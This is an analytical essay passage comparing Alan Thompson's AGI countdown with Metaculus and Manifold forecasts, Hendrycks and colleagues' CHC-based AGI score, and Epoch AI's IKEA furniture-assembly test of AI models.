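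The date for general AI moved more than two and a half years earlier, while the countdown rose by three or four points. Metaculus medians can also move later. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the 2023 median for weakly general AI was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the 2020 median. The median is now later than January 2026. Thompson's count has never fallen. That is reasonable for a measure of progress, but it means he has never used the count to admit that he was too optimistic.

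Thompson wrote in October 2026 that the assembly demonstration "looks imminent". Metaculus forecasters give only a 25% chance of AGI before late March 2028, although their question also requires three other criteria to be met. Recent robot results support Thompson's view. In November 2026 he logged Gemini Robotics 2.5, which closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, up from 0% for the version released in July. He noted that it had not yet assembled anything that involved several steps and fasteners.

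The Metaculus forecasts are also hard to reconcile with each other. A smaller group of forecasters expects superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians can't strictly be added this way, but the result suggests that many forecasters either think building a model car is harder for AI than reaching superintelligence, or answered one question without considering the other.

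### 97% of the way and a 3% chance

In May 2026, traders on Manifold gave AGI a 3% chance of arriving before 2027, while the countdown stood at 97%. The countdown measures progress towards AGI, not the chance of it arriving in the next eight months, so someone who expected the last three percentage points to take two years could agree with both figures.

Thompson and the Manifold traders probably do disagree, though. The Manifold market has no physical requirement, so slow progress in robotics can't explain the low price. If the traders had shared Thompson's view of how models compare with the median person, they would have bet much more on AGI. They may have had a higher standard for mental ability in mind, or expected the moderators to be strict. The price is also weak evidence because the market uses play money, and one trader argued for betting against AGI because the winnings would be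 useless if it arrived.

### Are crowd forecasts becoming irrelevant?

The Metaculus criteria could be met too early or too late. All the tasks are short, so a system might pass every one and still be unable to hold down a job for a month. On the other hand, a system that could do all office work but couldn't control a robot would fail the harder question's criteria, as would a very capable chatbot that gave itself away in the Turing test by refusing to discuss chemical weapons. In April 2026, the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76%, so traders thought the system that met the criteria would probably not deserve to be called AGI. But only seven people had traded, and the outcome depends on what the market's creator feels comfortable calling AGI.

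Forecasters also disagree about how accurate Metaculus is on AI. On 13 AI questions, the community forecast from a year ahead had an average Brier score of 0.254, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. Another analysis, of 64 AI questions, found a score of 0.207, which is better than guessing. Neither score is much evidence of how accurate Metaculus is about a date as distant as 2030. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of what five kinds of experts predict, concludes that none of the forecasts seem especially reliable.

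Thompson went further in January 2024, writing that crowd estimates of exponential growth "may be becoming irrelevant". DeepMind had just released AlphaGeometry, which solved Olympiad geometry problems at close to the level of an average gold medallist. Metaculus forecasters expected an open-source AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in January 2028, but Thompson thought it would now happen sooner.

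He was right that the date was too late. OpenAI and Google both achieved gold-medal results in July 2025, each scoring 35 out of 42 according to Willison in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Their models were not open-source, so these results did not resolve the Metaculus question. That November, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model, DeepSeekMath-V2, and reported a gold-level score on the same problems. Whether or not that meets every detail of the Metaculus rules, an open model had reached the standard about two years ahead of the forecast.

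But by October 2024 the forecasters had moved from 2028 to a median of July 2026, and in August 2025 Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) stood at 15 August 2026. These forecasts were still too late, but by much less than those Thompson had criticised.

More recent evidence supports his general complaint. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were also too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Forecasts are still relevant, because a reader can correct for a consistent error. Todd suggests doing this with the company leaders, since six to 18 months would have been about right when they said six months.

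### A score for one model at a time

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also gives progress as a percentage, but includes the weights used to calculate it. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Dan Hendrycks, the lead author, earlier helped create MMLU and APPS, the two written tests in the harder Metaculus question.

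"A Definition of AGI" bases its categories on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. The score covers ten domains worth 10 points each, which are divided among narrower abilities. Long-term memory storage, for example, has four points for learning associations, three for remembering the gist of a story or film, and three for exact recall. A typical test is to ask the model to repeat a grocery list the user gave it earlier.

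| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The team first reported 58% for GPT-5, the figure Thompson quotes, and later changed it to 57%. Because GPT-5 dates from August 2025, its score is weak evidence about the models of late 2026 and is not directly comparable with the countdown's 99%.

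This method also relies on judgement. People grade many of the tasks by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals and that other weights would be reasonable. They say the total can mislead, since a model that scored 90% overall but zero for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores.

A follow-up paper shows how much the method of averaging matters. An ordinary average lets full marks in mathematics make up for a zero in memory. The *Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* instead uses a family of averages,

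M(p) = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p),

where each x is a domain score between 0 and 1. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, 57% for GPT-5. Lower values of p penalise uneven scores more: p = 0.5 gives 49%, and as p approaches zero the result falls to zero, because one of the ten scores is zero. Combining the results over a range of p gives GPT-5 about 24%.

### Thompson's four objections

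Thompson replied to the paper on 16 October 2025 by comparing its scores with his own figures of 48% for GPT-4 and 88% for OpenAI's o3, which he considers comparable to GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode. But his figures are the countdown's totals when those models came out, including points added over the years for other systems, rather than scores for the models themselves. GPT-4 added six points, and o3 added four.

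**The target is too high.** Thompson objects that 100% on the new score represents a "highly proficient" and well-educated person, when AGI should mean matching the median human. The paper does set a higher bar, although his claim that AGI has always meant median ability doesn't fit his own fuller definition. But the higher bar explains little of the gap. GPT-5 already got full marks in mathematics, including calculus, which most adults can't do. A lower target would have added some points in other areas, but GPT-5 would still have lost all ten points for remembering things from one day to the next, an ability most adults have.

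**The theory of intelligence is controversial.** Thompson cites a 2019 call for an "annulment" of CHC theory, which joins two older theories. He also notes that Kevin McGrew, a co-author of the paper, has called general intelligence a statistical artefact. CHC theory has serious critics, and Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to two critiques from 2019. But the score adds up ten separate results, so it doesn't depend on whether general intelligence exists. Thompson also supports his embodiment requirement with the Wechsler and Stanford-Binet tests, and according to the paper, almost all major intelligence tests now follow CHC theory to some extent. A better objection is that the theory describes how abilities vary among people, and machines' abilities may not divide up in the same way.

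**The score leaves out physical skills.** Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that can do almost all human work, including physical tasks. Thompson's objection, like the one about Stephen Hawking, is about what "AGI" should mean. It can't explain why his number is higher, because adding physical skill as an eleventh domain and giving GPT-5 nothing for it would lower the team's score from 57% to about 52%.

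Thompson suggests that the authors are biased, and singles out a long-time AI critic from New York University. This is evidently Gary Marcus, the only one of the 33 authors based there. The others include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. An author's opinions don't show that a score is wrong, and a team determined to find fault would probably not have given full marks for mathematics and writing. Anyone who suspects an unfair grade can repeat that part of the test.

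The weight given to continual learning explains more of the gap than these objections do. Both sides think a model should keep learning after training. Hendrycks and colleagues give long-term memory storage ten points, and GPT-5 got none of them. Thompson gave one point to Nested Learning in November 2025. In October 2026 he logged its successor from Google, which stores new information in short-term memory and moves it to long-term memory during a "sleep" phase. The model learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, without forgetting the first. Thompson called this kind of learning "one of the last missing pieces" but left the count at 99%, so he apparently considered the advance worth less than a point.

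### People who think AGI has already arrived

Some people think even 99% is too low. Besides Jensen Huang and Mark Gubrud, Thompson lists two more who declared in 2026 that AGI was here. Ali Ghodsi of UC Berkeley and the software company Databricks said in May, "I think we already have AGI." In August the computer scientist Paul Graham argued that people in 1980 would have called current models AGI if they had seen them.

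Graham was talking about models, not robots, so by his standard Thompson's physical requirement is too strict. But although people in 1980 would certainly have been amazed by a conversation with a current model, they might have changed their minds after working with it for a few weeks. They might also have expected a machine with general human abilities to be able to make coffee.

Todd gave reasons for doubt in *Do we already have AGI?*: models were worse than children at Pokémon (a game that takes days to finish), weaker than experts at new research, and unable to make a sandwich. The research objection is less convincing now, since AI systems regularly make new discoveries. The sandwich objection is closer to Thompson's own reason for withholding the last percentage point.

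### Epoch AI's data and its furniture test

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, keeps a database of AI models. Thompson's Models Table is similar and covers more than 500 large language models. Any size either list gives for a closed model such as GPT-4 must be an outside estimate. The countdown's percentage doesn't come from either list, and even a perfect record of every model's size would not show how near AGI is. Readers could think Thompson calculates the percentage from the Models Table, because he links to it from many countdown entries, including some about robots.

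Epoch AI's test of furniture assembly is more relevant to the final point. Thompson reports in *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* that Epoch bought a shoe rack, a bed frame and a chest of drawers from IKEA. Its staff assembled them with deliberate mistakes, sometimes continuing the assembly to hide an error, and took 60 photographs. Each AI model received the manual and a photograph, and had to find every mistake or give the next step. The best score rose from 28% for a model released in November 2025 to 80% for GPT-6 Astra ten months later.

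Thompson headed his entry "GPT-6 Astra scores 80% in IKEA furniture assembly builds". The heading is misleading, because people built the furniture and the model only looked at pictures of it. Epoch drew a narrower conclusion, that AI might soon be able to guide people reliably through assembly and repairs. Thompson is clearer about the difference in his note below the heading, and he gave the result no points.

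In the same note, he cites separate tests in which GPT-6 Astra controlled real robot arms. It put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but succeeded only 10% of the time at inserting a part with millimetre precision, which fitting a dowel requires. In July, Gemini Robotics 2 had succeeded 89.6% of the time on a different insertion test. Thompson lets the abilities come from different systems, so these results bring the last point closer than they would under the Metaculus rule, which requires a single system that can do everything.
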